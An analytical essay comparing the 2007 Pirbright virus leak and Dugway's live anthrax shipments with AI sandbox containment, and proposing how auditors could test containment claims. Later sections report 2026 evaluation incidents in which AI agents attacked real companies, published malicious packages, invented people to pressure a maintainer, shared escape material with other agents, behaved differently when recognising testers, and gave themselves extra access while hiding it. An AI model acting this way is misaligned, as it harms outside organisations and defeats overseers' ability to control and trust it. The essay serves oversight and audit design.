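The site's design allowed for some live virus in the drains, because a second treatment plant held all the waste in caustic soda for 24 hours before releasing it to the sewer. The pipes between Merial and that plant had to be watertight, but the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, found that they weren't. Its report *Foot and Mouth outbreak in Surrey* (2007) lists cracked pipes, tree roots growing through them and unsealed manholes. The HSE concluded that contaminated water had probably leaked into the soil, that heavy rain in July may have made this worse, and that builders' vehicles then carried the soil past the farm. Lorries with uncovered loads of earth used the lane beside it on 20 and 25 July.

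The drains are the best explanation for the escape, since investigators found no fault in the air filters and no evidence of sabotage, but the timing is a little tight. Merial released the debris from its first batch on 22 and 23 July, so the lorries on 20 July could not have carried virus from it. Those on 25 July could have, but the first animal had blisters by about 26 July, and the disease usually takes three to five days to appear. It can take as little as one day, though, and Merial may have released some virus earlier when it cleaned its tanks. Nobody found live virus in the soil, and Spratt warned that the cause might never be established.

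The government banned the movement of livestock across Great Britain and culled infected herds. It declared the outbreak over on 8 September, but a farmer reported a new case three days later. Anderson (2008), in *Foot and Mouth Disease 2007*, counted eight infected premises in all and put the cost at £47 million for the ministry and £100 million for the livestock industry, excluding losses in other industries. Genetic analysis showed that the September cases descended from the August ones, not from a second escape.

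### Four years of letters about the pipes

The Biotechnology and Biological Sciences Research Council, a public research funder, owned the site and leased it to the institute, which sublet part of it to Merial. The worst pipes carried Merial's waste across the institute's land. The institute ran the final treatment plant and charged Merial by volume. The Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs (Defra) licensed both organisations to handle the virus.

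All four had exchanged letters about replacing the pipes since 2003. They disagreed about the cost, the specification and how much of the pipework was Merial's responsibility. A £121 million plan to rebuild the institute's laboratories added to the reluctance to pay for new pipes, since the buildings above them would soon be demolished.

The institute's safety officer spent four years trying to get the money. He did not know that Merial expected live virus in its waste, and that fact would have been his best argument for the funding. Merial's site director knew, and so did Defra, which had told Merial in August 2004 that the waste had to be contained until the final treatment was complete. The site director was also largely responsible for biological safety at Merial, so the person who judged the risk also had to keep production going.

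Merial's licence required it to treat everything that left the laboratory until the virus was "no longer infectious". Defra counted the drains as part of the high-containment area, so waste in them had arguably not left yet, although a literal reading of the licence would rule out live virus there. Farmers Weekly's *Foot and mouth disease outbreak reports published* (2007) notes that the HSE found Merial had met its duty to treat the waste before sending it on. Merial could therefore comply while relying on a pipe that the institute had to maintain.

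### Why the inspectors didn't act

Defra inspected the site while paying for much of the work there and buying from Merial. Spratt put Defra's share of the institute's work at Pirbright at about 65 per cent, while the budget table in Anderson shows 43 per cent of income. The two may measure different things, but Defra was the largest customer on either figure.

The conflict of interest was probably indirect. The institute had begun to include laboratory upkeep in its prices, and Defra had received no extra money to cover this, so it could afford fewer projects. If Defra had insisted on expensive repairs, it might have had to pay for some of them out of the same research budget. Neither review shows that an inspector was lenient with the site to protect Defra's research.

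The inspections were weak. They took place about once a year and did not test any part of the facilities. A second agency inspected Merial's vaccine production, but the two agencies did not exchange reports. The maximum fine for breaking a licence was £5,000. Defra's inspector knew that live virus was probably getting into the drains, but he trusted the final treatment to kill it. That treatment could protect the public sewer, but not the pipes leading to the treatment plant. Defra never formally reported the risk to senior managers, and Anderson blamed the whole system rather than the inspector, who had few resources.

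Bill Callaghan, who reviewed the regulations for the government, thought an independent inspector such as the HSE would have seen the letters and "taken steps to ensure the drains were functioning properly", according to the *Sixth Report* of the House of Commons Select Committee on Innovation, Universities, Science and Skills. Callaghan had chaired the commission that oversaw the HSE, so he was not a neutral judge of it, but later events support his view. Merial lost its licence in August, and the government made repairs to the drains a condition of getting it back. The repairs took about three months, after four years of letters about the drains.

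### What changed, and the second leak

The government accepted all of the HSE's and Spratt's recommendations, according to The Cattle Site's *Publication Of Reports Into Foot And Mouth Outbreak In Surrey* (2007), but the results were uneven.

| Recommendation | What followed |
|---|---|
| Make the shared drains watertight | Repaired before Merial restarted |
| Stop live virus from entering the drains | New conditions for Merial, but live virus got in again in November |
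| Make the institute and Merial share information about risks | A licence condition that they had not met when Merial restarted |
| Consider an independent inspector | The HSE took over inspection and enforcement after Callaghan's review |
| Consider common rules for human and animal diseases | A new order on animal diseases in 2008, still separate from the rules on human ones |
| Replace the old laboratories urgently | Ministers were still awaiting a business case when they responded to Anderson's review |

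Merial got its licence back on 6 November 2007. On 19 November a faulty valve at its plant again released live virus into the drains, but this time the pipes contained it.

The repaired pipes had worked under real conditions, but the two organisations had not agreed on how they would share information, as the new licence required. The institute told Anderson it didn't know that Merial had resumed production. Officials had inspected, tested or reviewed the required changes before approving the licence, but they evidently let it go ahead without this agreement. The minister then kept Merial shut until 25 February 2008, when he was satisfied that an agreement was in place.

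The 2008 reform only partly separated the ministry from the inspectors. Defra still issues the licences, while the HSE inspects and prosecutes on its behalf. The HSE has since prosecuted the institute, now called the Pirbright Institute, for later licence breaches that released no virus. The institute pleaded guilty and paid a £22,000 fine.

### Live anthrax in the post

Nobody at Pirbright had tested whether the acid killed the virus in Merial's debris. The US Army did test its anthrax, but the test was too weak to show that the bacteria were dead.

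Dugway Proving Ground, an Army site in Utah, irradiated anthrax spores to kill them, then sent them to laboratories that needed harmless samples for research or for testing detectors. In May 2015 a private company in Maryland found that bacteria from its sample could still grow. The Defense Department's review committee reported in July that Dugway had sent live spores to 86 laboratories in the United States and seven other countries over more than a decade. Of the 33 batches Dugway still had in stock, 17 contained live spores. The Government Accountability Office later counted 575 shipments to 194 laboratories and contractors. Nobody is known to have fallen ill.

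Dugway's staff checked each batch after radiation by trying to grow bacteria from a small sample, which can easily miss a few surviving spores. If ten live spores remain in a batch and staff test 5 per cent of the liquid, the chance that the sample contains none of them is 0.95^10, or about 60 per cent, so most such batches would pass. The review committee also found that the Army's laboratories lacked good data on how to kill the spores reliably and how to check that they had.

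Years without complaints had made the procedure look sound, but the recipients believed the spores were dead and had little reason to check. Pirbright similarly had had no known escape since 1960, though its drains had probably leaked for years.

### Drains and sandboxes

OpenAI's package service was a shared outlet like the Pirbright drains, and some staff had known for weeks that it leaked. OpenAI owned both the sandboxes and the service, but a developer that rents computers from a cloud company, or lets another firm run its tests, could end up with responsibility split as it was at Pirbright. Spratt advised that each organisation there should control all of its own safety measures. For AI, that would mean giving each high-risk test its own supporting services, or naming one person who can shut down a shared service for everyone.

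A government department that both buys and inspects a developer's models would have the same conflict of interest as Defra. Even an honest department would have a reason not to stop unsafe work, because doing so would interrupt its own supply. Evaluators who depend on developers for access have a similar conflict.

Both cases also suggest that each barrier should be tested as if the one before it had failed. At Pirbright, engineers could have checked whether the pipes leaked without knowing how much virus survived the acid. An inspector at an AI developer could put a harmless program inside the package service and see whether it can reach the internet, even if no agent is supposed to be able to get into the service. Mock attacks test the barriers across a whole site, but a test of one connection is cheaper and easier to repeat.

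The comparison is imperfect because an AI agent may try thousands of routes out of a sandbox and tell other agents which one worked, whereas a virus doesn't look for cracks. A small flaw that would leak only occasionally in a pipe may therefore let agents out of a sandbox every time once one has found it. A record without known escapes is also weaker evidence of safety for a sandbox than for a pipe, because the next model may be better at finding flaws.

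Software is usually easier to repair than underground pipes, so a developer has less excuse than Pirbright for leaving a known fault unfixed for years. But a repaired pipe normally stays sound for a long time, while an engineer can reopen a closed network connection with one careless change the day after an inspection. A sandbox therefore needs automatic checks before every high-risk test, even though a yearly inspection might be enough for drains.

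Tracing an escaped AI agent would also differ from tracing the virus. Scientists used the virus's genetic material to link it to Pirbright within a day of confirming the disease. An agent leaves no such material on the computers it enters, so investigators depend on logs, which the agent may be able to alter. They could learn more from intact logs than from sequencing, since sequencing never showed which of the two organisations had released the virus.

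## Who could audit a containment claim

Defra's inspectors visited Pirbright about once a year but did not test the pipes. To do better at an AI developer, an auditor has to try to break the containment as well as read about it, and needs claims specific enough that a test could show them to be false.

### Three claims and how to test them

A developer might claim that its test agents cannot reach the internet, that its staff act on every severe alert within 30 minutes, and that nobody can copy its model weights out of the company. An auditor would need different evidence to check each claim.

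| Claim | Evidence to collect | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Test agents cannot reach the internet | A map of every network connection, including those of supporting services; logs on a system the agents can't reach; attempts to get out from inside the sandbox | Any open route to an outside computer, even if no agent has used it |
| Staff act on severe alerts within 30 minutes | Alert logs, duty rosters, unannounced drills | An alert that staff left for longer, or dismissed without recording a reason |
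| Nobody can copy the weights out | A register of every copy; lists of the people and programs with access; attempts to remove a dummy file | A copy missing from the register, or a dummy file that gets out |

A network's configuration files record what the engineers meant to build, which may differ from what they built. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes tests in which the company told its models they had no internet access, although the test machines were online. Anthropic attributes the mistake to a misunderstanding with Irregular, the contractor that supplied the test environments. The earliest incidents date from April, and neither company noticed the mistake until late July. A harmless program that tried to contact an outside server from those machines would have revealed the mistake immediately.

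An auditor's check of a sandbox is valid only until someone changes the network. Brundage and colleagues call this problem "configuration drift" and want audit findings to lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold. Under that rule, any change to the sandbox's connections could end the auditor's approval.

The auditor also needs a complete list of the tests, including those of research prototypes. To look for missing tests, the auditor can compare the list with the developer's records of computing use and ask what any unexplained computing was for.

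The 30-minute claim has a different weakness, because the time starts only when an alert fires. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, received an alert about its own tests. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour, according to AISI's *Incident Report*, but agents had already been acting against real people and organisations for up to three days. A developer that monitors its agents badly could still answer alerts quickly. In a drill, the auditor should have a harmless program do something forbidden and count the minutes from that act.

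Whether someone can copy the weights depends on who is trying. In 2024, researchers at RAND proposed five security levels for model weights, each defined by the strongest attacker that a developer could probably stop:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
- **Level 2:** professional hackers looking for easy targets.
- **Level 3:** criminal syndicates and insiders.
- **Level 4:** routine operations by the most capable state hacking agencies.
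- **Level 5:** those agencies' top-priority operations.

This gives the auditor a question that is easier to answer. A developer at level 3 could honestly claim that criminals can't take its weights while conceding that a foreign intelligence service might. The RAND researchers thought level 5 would require help from national security agencies, so no auditor should expect to certify it soon.

An auditor can also test individual defences. Suppose the weights fill one terabyte and the developer limits outgoing data to one megabyte per second. Copying the weights out would take more than 11 days, which gives the monitoring staff time to notice. The auditor could try to send out a dummy file of the same size to see whether the limit holds and how soon someone intervenes.

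RAND's levels would be a good standard for the claim about weights but a poor one for the other two claims. A developer could protect its weights against state hackers and still run an agent on a machine with an open internet connection. The claim about internet access needs a standard that describes the agents to be contained, much as the nuclear regulator describes the attackers a plant must defend against.

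### How many clean runs are enough

A developer may offer simpler evidence that it ran the agents many times and none escaped. How much this proves depends on the number of runs.

Suppose every run has the same chance *p* of ending in an escape, and no run affects another. The chance that *n* runs are all clean is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. The largest escape rate that the auditor can't rule out with 95 per cent confidence is the one that would still produce *n* clean runs 5 per cent of the time:

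(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. After 300 clean runs, the true escape rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. At that rate, the developer could expect 300 escapes in its next 30,000 runs. To limit the expected number to one, an auditor would need to show that the rate was at most 1 in 30,000, which takes 90,000 clean runs.

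Real failures have been rare enough for a small audit to miss. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* reports that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations in its test environments, usually after hundreds of steps. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, an audit of 300 runs would find nothing 97 per cent of the time. Anthropic found six affected runs among the 141,006 it reviewed, or about one in 23,500.

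If staff answer 60 unannounced alert drills on time, they could still be missing 5 per cent of alerts. At one drill a week, getting even that much assurance takes about 14 months. Logs of past alerts would provide more cases sooner, but only if severe alerts are common, which would itself be worrying.

The 3/*n* rule also assumes that the runs are independent, but AI agents' runs have repeatedly turned out not to be. During AISI's tests, one agent posted public messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left them accounts, other material and instructions, which later agents found and used. OpenAI's agents did much the same through their message boards. Once one agent finds a way out and tells the rest, the chance that the next run ends in an escape is far higher than the chance estimated from the clean runs.

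Shared infrastructure causes a similar problem even if the agents never communicate. If 300 agents all use the same package service, the auditor has mostly tested one package service. If the auditor instead spreads the 300 runs over ten separately built sandboxes, and the runs in each sandbox tend to succeed or fail together, the evidence is equivalent to about ten independent runs. The exact formula, which is more accurate than 3/*n* when *n* is small, then gives an upper bound of 26 per cent instead of 1 per cent. With a single sandbox, the bound is 95 per cent, which is too high to be useful.

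Agents may also behave differently when someone is testing them. Krywko describes an August 2026 experiment in which Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, gave models the same tasks but varied who they appeared to be working for. The differences were small on average, but the models were more cautious when that person appeared to be on an AI company's staff. Older models' written reasoning sometimes mentioned that they had recognised the person. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, says this no longer happens with newer models, so an auditor may not be able to tell when recognition has affected a result.

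In Anthropic's incidents, the models made the opposite mistake. They believed they were in a simulation, so they attacked real companies they might otherwise have left alone. An auditor's test results could therefore look better or worse than the agent's real behaviour, depending on what the agent thinks is going on. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't think anyone is looking. Steinhardt objects that random samples don't reveal new problems before they happen.

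An agent with an easy task has little reason to leave its sandbox, so thousands of clean runs on easy tasks prove little. OpenAI's and AISI's agents both misbehaved on tasks that were impossible, or that the agents believed they couldn't solve within the rules, so an audit should also include such tasks.

Running many tests is a good way to catch frequent failures, but clean runs are weak evidence that an agent cannot escape. If a network has no route out, no agent can use it to escape, whatever that agent believes or has learned from others. An auditor may therefore learn more from an hour spent tracing connections than from 90,000 clean runs.

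### Evaluators whose own tests leaked

Anyone who tests containment by running dangerous agents also has to contain them. In the summer of 2026, several outside evaluators failed to do so.

Irregular, a start-up with offices in Israel and the United States, tests models for several leading developers. According to Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during tests with Irregular.

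Anthropic has given the most detailed account. It found three incidents, each with a different model and a different fictional scenario:

- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company whose web address matched the name of Irregular's fictional target. It obtained credentials and access to several hundred rows of production data. In all four runs it recognised that the system was real but carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, including one at a security company.
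- An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped after concluding that the company was real.

Two of the three companies had not noticed anything until Anthropic told them. Anthropic still hadn't managed to reach the third when it published its account.

Meta also said its case arose because its evaluator had misconfigured a test of its Muse Spark model, according to EDRM (2026), an organisation for legal technology specialists. Semafor includes OpenAI among the developers that pointed to a misconfiguration involving Irregular. That case was separate from the Hugging Face breach, in which OpenAI ran the tests itself.

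Irregular says all the disclosures after Anthropic's concern the same underlying issue, which it traces to a single test scenario. Its engineers had searched for companies with the fictional name but missed the little-known website that used it. This explains why several clients had similar incidents, but it fits only one of Anthropic's three scenarios well. For the other two, Irregular mainly cites general problems with internet access.

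Irregular's working conditions may also have contributed. The company usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which can involve thousands of simulations. These are hard to monitor because the models are supposed to be hacking, so ordinary security software flags nearly everything they do. But it is much easier to check whether a machine is online than whether a hacking attempt is legitimate. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the think tank IAPS told Semafor that preventing internet access is a matter of "basic control measures". Irregular has since cut off internet access for the models it tests.

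Clients share the responsibility, because Anthropic had not checked the connections either. A developer's claim about its test agents should therefore cover tests run by contractors, and an auditor should be able to inspect those contractors' systems. Otherwise the developer could move its riskiest tests to a contractor and still make a truthful claim about its own network.

Anthropic's first explanation also shows why outsiders should check a developer's account of its models. In July, the company considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, which is how well models follow their developer's intentions. In a later assessment, Anthropic identified two recurring alignment problems. The models tended to disregard evidence that they were on the real internet and were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

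AISI's case was different because it had deliberately connected its agents to the internet, to measure what a model could do under the conditions a capable human attacker would have. It had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking. It ran one hacking challenge 122 times with seven models, and in 10 runs an agent took action against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

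In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several people to persuade the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admits that in several cases only human vigilance prevented it.

Nine of the 10 affected runs apparently used Mythos 5, or about 21 per cent of the 43 runs with that model. An auditor shouldn't treat this as a general rate of misbehaviour, because the agents reused each other's material and the instructions in some runs wrongly suggested that the task had no legitimate solution.

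No agent escaped AISI's sandbox, so a claim that "agents cannot leave the sandbox" would have been true even while one agent was pressuring a stranger to approve its code. A useful claim about a test with internet access would also have to specify which outside systems the agent may contact and what it may do there.

AISI detected the activity through its general security monitoring, because it had no system for watching a test as it ran. It has now promised one, along with tighter network controls. It published its account on 4 August, a week after the alert. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reports that a second testing organisation disclosed incidents the same day.

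The evaluators understand this kind of testing better than almost anyone else, and these failures don't disqualify them from auditing. But the failures mean that an auditor should have to prove its own containment before bringing powerful agents into an audit. Many checks need only a harmless program.

### What METR could see by invitation

METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the broadest example of what an evaluator can learn when developers cooperate. According to The Decoder, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and much non-public information. METR called the report the first industry-wide assessment of the risk that agents used inside AI companies will act against their developers' intentions. The report documents 44 incidents, including some in which agents gave themselves extra access rights and tried to hide what they had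 done.

An outsider working with only one company could not have shown that the problem was so widespread. METR also published its warning before the July attack on Hugging Face. But METR could not make any developer fix its sandboxes, and any developer could decline to take part.

METR's later work at Anthropic shows how much the terms of a review can vary, even between the same two organisations. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed the company's own account of the risks from its models. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could redact the review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions. But if Anthropic had vetoed the review, readers would not have learned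 of it unless someone leaked it.

METR had better access when it investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at the company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions and tell readers that important evidence was missing, as it could in its August work on OpenAI. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing details could help other developers move faster, increasing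 the risks that worried METR.

The risk of helping competitors may be a good reason to withhold research methods, but it is a less persuasive reason to withhold containment results. An auditor can report that an agent reached the internet, and that staff took two hours to stop it, without giving competitors anything useful. Exact flaws should stay secret until the developer has repaired them, and network maps perhaps for longer, but times, counts and verdicts usually don't need to be secret.

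METR's agreement with Anthropic for investigating the breaches at Irregular's clients looks stronger on access. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and receive confidential information from employees. The work runs for eight weeks and can be extended if both sides agree. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic has also said it is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers, but notes that the arrangement falls far short of the independence required of bank examiners.

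Auditors probably learn more from talking to staff than from reading more files. Chiodo argues that giving an auditor a million documents is as useless as giving none, because auditors need people who can explain them. But he also worries that evaluators who work in a company's offices will make friends there and find it hard to criticise the company. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". A developer could reduce this risk by limiting how long each evaluator stays, though every new evaluator would need time to learn the systems.

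### Comparing the possible auditors

No existing organisation has all the skills, access, independence and legal power that the job needs.

| Candidate | Skill | Access | Independence | Power to compel | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR and similar nonprofits | Strong on agents' behaviour | By invitation | METR takes no fee but needs invitations | None | Usually subject to redaction, sometimes to a veto |
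| Commercial security firms | Strong on networks and break-ins | By contract | The client pays | None | Usually only with the client's consent |
| Accounting-style auditors | Strong on records and sampling, weaker on agents | By contract | The client pays, under professional rules | None | Depends on the terms or the law |
| AVERI | Designs audits and standards | Doesn't carry out audits itself | Grants and donations, some from developers' staff | None | Free to publish its own research |
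| UK AI Security Institute | Strong on agents and hacking | By agreement with developers | Public money | None | Publishes its own reports, within its agreements |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing models and writing guidance | By agreement with developers | Public money, but in a department that promotes industry | None | The government decides |
| EU AI Office | Small safety staff, but can appoint experts | By law, for models the Act covers | Public money | Yes | Yes, except for confidential material |
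| State-licensed bodies | Depends on the licence | Depends on the law | Depends on who chooses and pays them | Only what the law grants | Depends on the law |

METR is probably best placed to work out why an agent tried to escape, while a security firm is better placed to find the open connection. METR and Redwood's attacks on OpenAI's monitoring suggest that the nonprofits can also test staff and software, but a full audit of a developer's networks would be much larger than any project either has published so far. Security firms have long experience of breaking into clients' systems with permission, but their loyalty to those clients is a weakness. Irregular timed its public account to follow its customers' statements. That may have been courteous and legally prudent, but a public auditor couldn't wait for its clients to speak first.

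Accounting firms know how to choose samples, preserve evidence and sign an opinion that others rely on. They would be good at checking whether staff answered alerts on time, but they might be much worse at judging whether a package service could let an agent escape. Reputable firms assessed the controls at Twitter and Facebook and still missed how the companies used their data. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a lead auditor could bring in subcontractors with the missing skills. For containment, an accounting firm could check the alert logs while a security firm attacked the sandbox.

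AVERI is unlikely to audit containment claims itself. Miles Brundage, its founder and a former head of policy research at OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that AVERI is a think tank and isn't trying to win large companies as customers. He expects accounting and testing firms, or new start-ups, to do the audits. In January AVERI had raised $7.5 million towards a target of $13 million, enough for 14 staff over two years. Some of its money came from current and former employees of frontier developers, though not from executives. AVERI could help write an audit standard for others to use, but the standard wouldn't bind anyone until a government adopted it.

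The UK institute has public money and strong technical staff, and developers trust it enough to let it test models with their filters off. It also disclosed its own failure within a week. But it has no legal right to enter a developer's offices, and its access to future models depends on staying on good terms with their makers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, has the same problem. It belongs to the agency that writes the government's voluntary technical standards, so it would be well placed to write a containment standard even if another body did the inspections.

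Only the EU AI Office can already demand a developer's model weights and access to the computers that run them. Its powers would suit a containment audit well, but its authority over unreleased models is disputed and it is short of staff. It could appoint a security firm to do the technical work while retaining the power to compel answers. California's licensed bodies might eventually do the same, but the state's auditor laws don't yet require any developer to hire one.

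Even the best-equipped auditor would struggle to rule out deliberate deception. Brundage and colleagues place the best current practice at the lowest of their four assurance levels, and they count an earlier METR review of an Anthropic risk report among the first audits to reach it. For the most advanced developers, they recommend the second level as a near-term goal, which requires more access to private information and less reliance on the company's word. An auditor at either level should say that a dishonest developer might have hidden something.

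### Who should choose and pay the auditor?

An auditor that charges no fee can still depend on the developer. METR accepts no compensation for its risk assessments and model evaluations, according to its *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, but it depends on developers for access and free use of their models. METR was able to evaluate DeepSeek and Qwen models without their developers' involvement because anyone can download those models. But nobody outside a company can inspect its sandbox without permission.

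Developers could instead pay into a common fund, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use, and an independent board could use it to hire auditors. No auditor would then lose income because one client disliked a report. Small developers could also afford an audit if the largest companies paid most of the cost. But pooled fees would do little to improve auditors' access, since a company could still withhold an embarrassing log. Developers might also use their influence to keep the fund's budget small, particularly if they had seats on the board.

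A developer that chooses its own auditor can look for a lenient one, and auditors who want more work have a reason to become known as lenient. A state authority could prevent this by assigning auditors from a list and changing them every few years. It would also have to check that an auditor doesn't already work for the developer or a rival.

Assigning auditors has drawbacks too. Officials may choose badly, and each new auditor is another organisation that could leak the developer's secrets. Frequent changes would also waste time, since METR needed weeks at OpenAI to discover that it had been reading only about a third of the relevant records. A term of three or four years, with no immediate renewal, might be a reasonable compromise.

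Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard contracts, and wait for a period before moving between auditing and industry. They want a body to oversee the auditors, modelled on the one that supervises the auditors of American public companies, with the power to withdraw accreditation for poor work. Such a body would help with containment, because outsiders who can't see a sandbox can't tell whether the auditor tested it properly. The overseers could repeat a few audits each year and compare the results.

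Of these remedies, having the state assign auditors and pay them from pooled fees seems the most useful, but only if the law also gives auditors the right to enter, demand records and publish a verdict. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has promised that the company won't redact its embedded evaluators' findings merely because they are unfavourable, though it would keep the right to remove proprietary or security-sensitive material. Edwards expects such decisions to be political and commercial rather than technical. A regulator could settle disputes over redactions by reading the full text and deciding what the public may see, as the NTSB does with privileged material from airlines.

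The authority should also set the timetable. Irregular had two or three days to run thousands of simulations because its clients wanted to release their models. An assigned auditor working to the developer's launch date would have the same reason to skip checking whether the machines were online.
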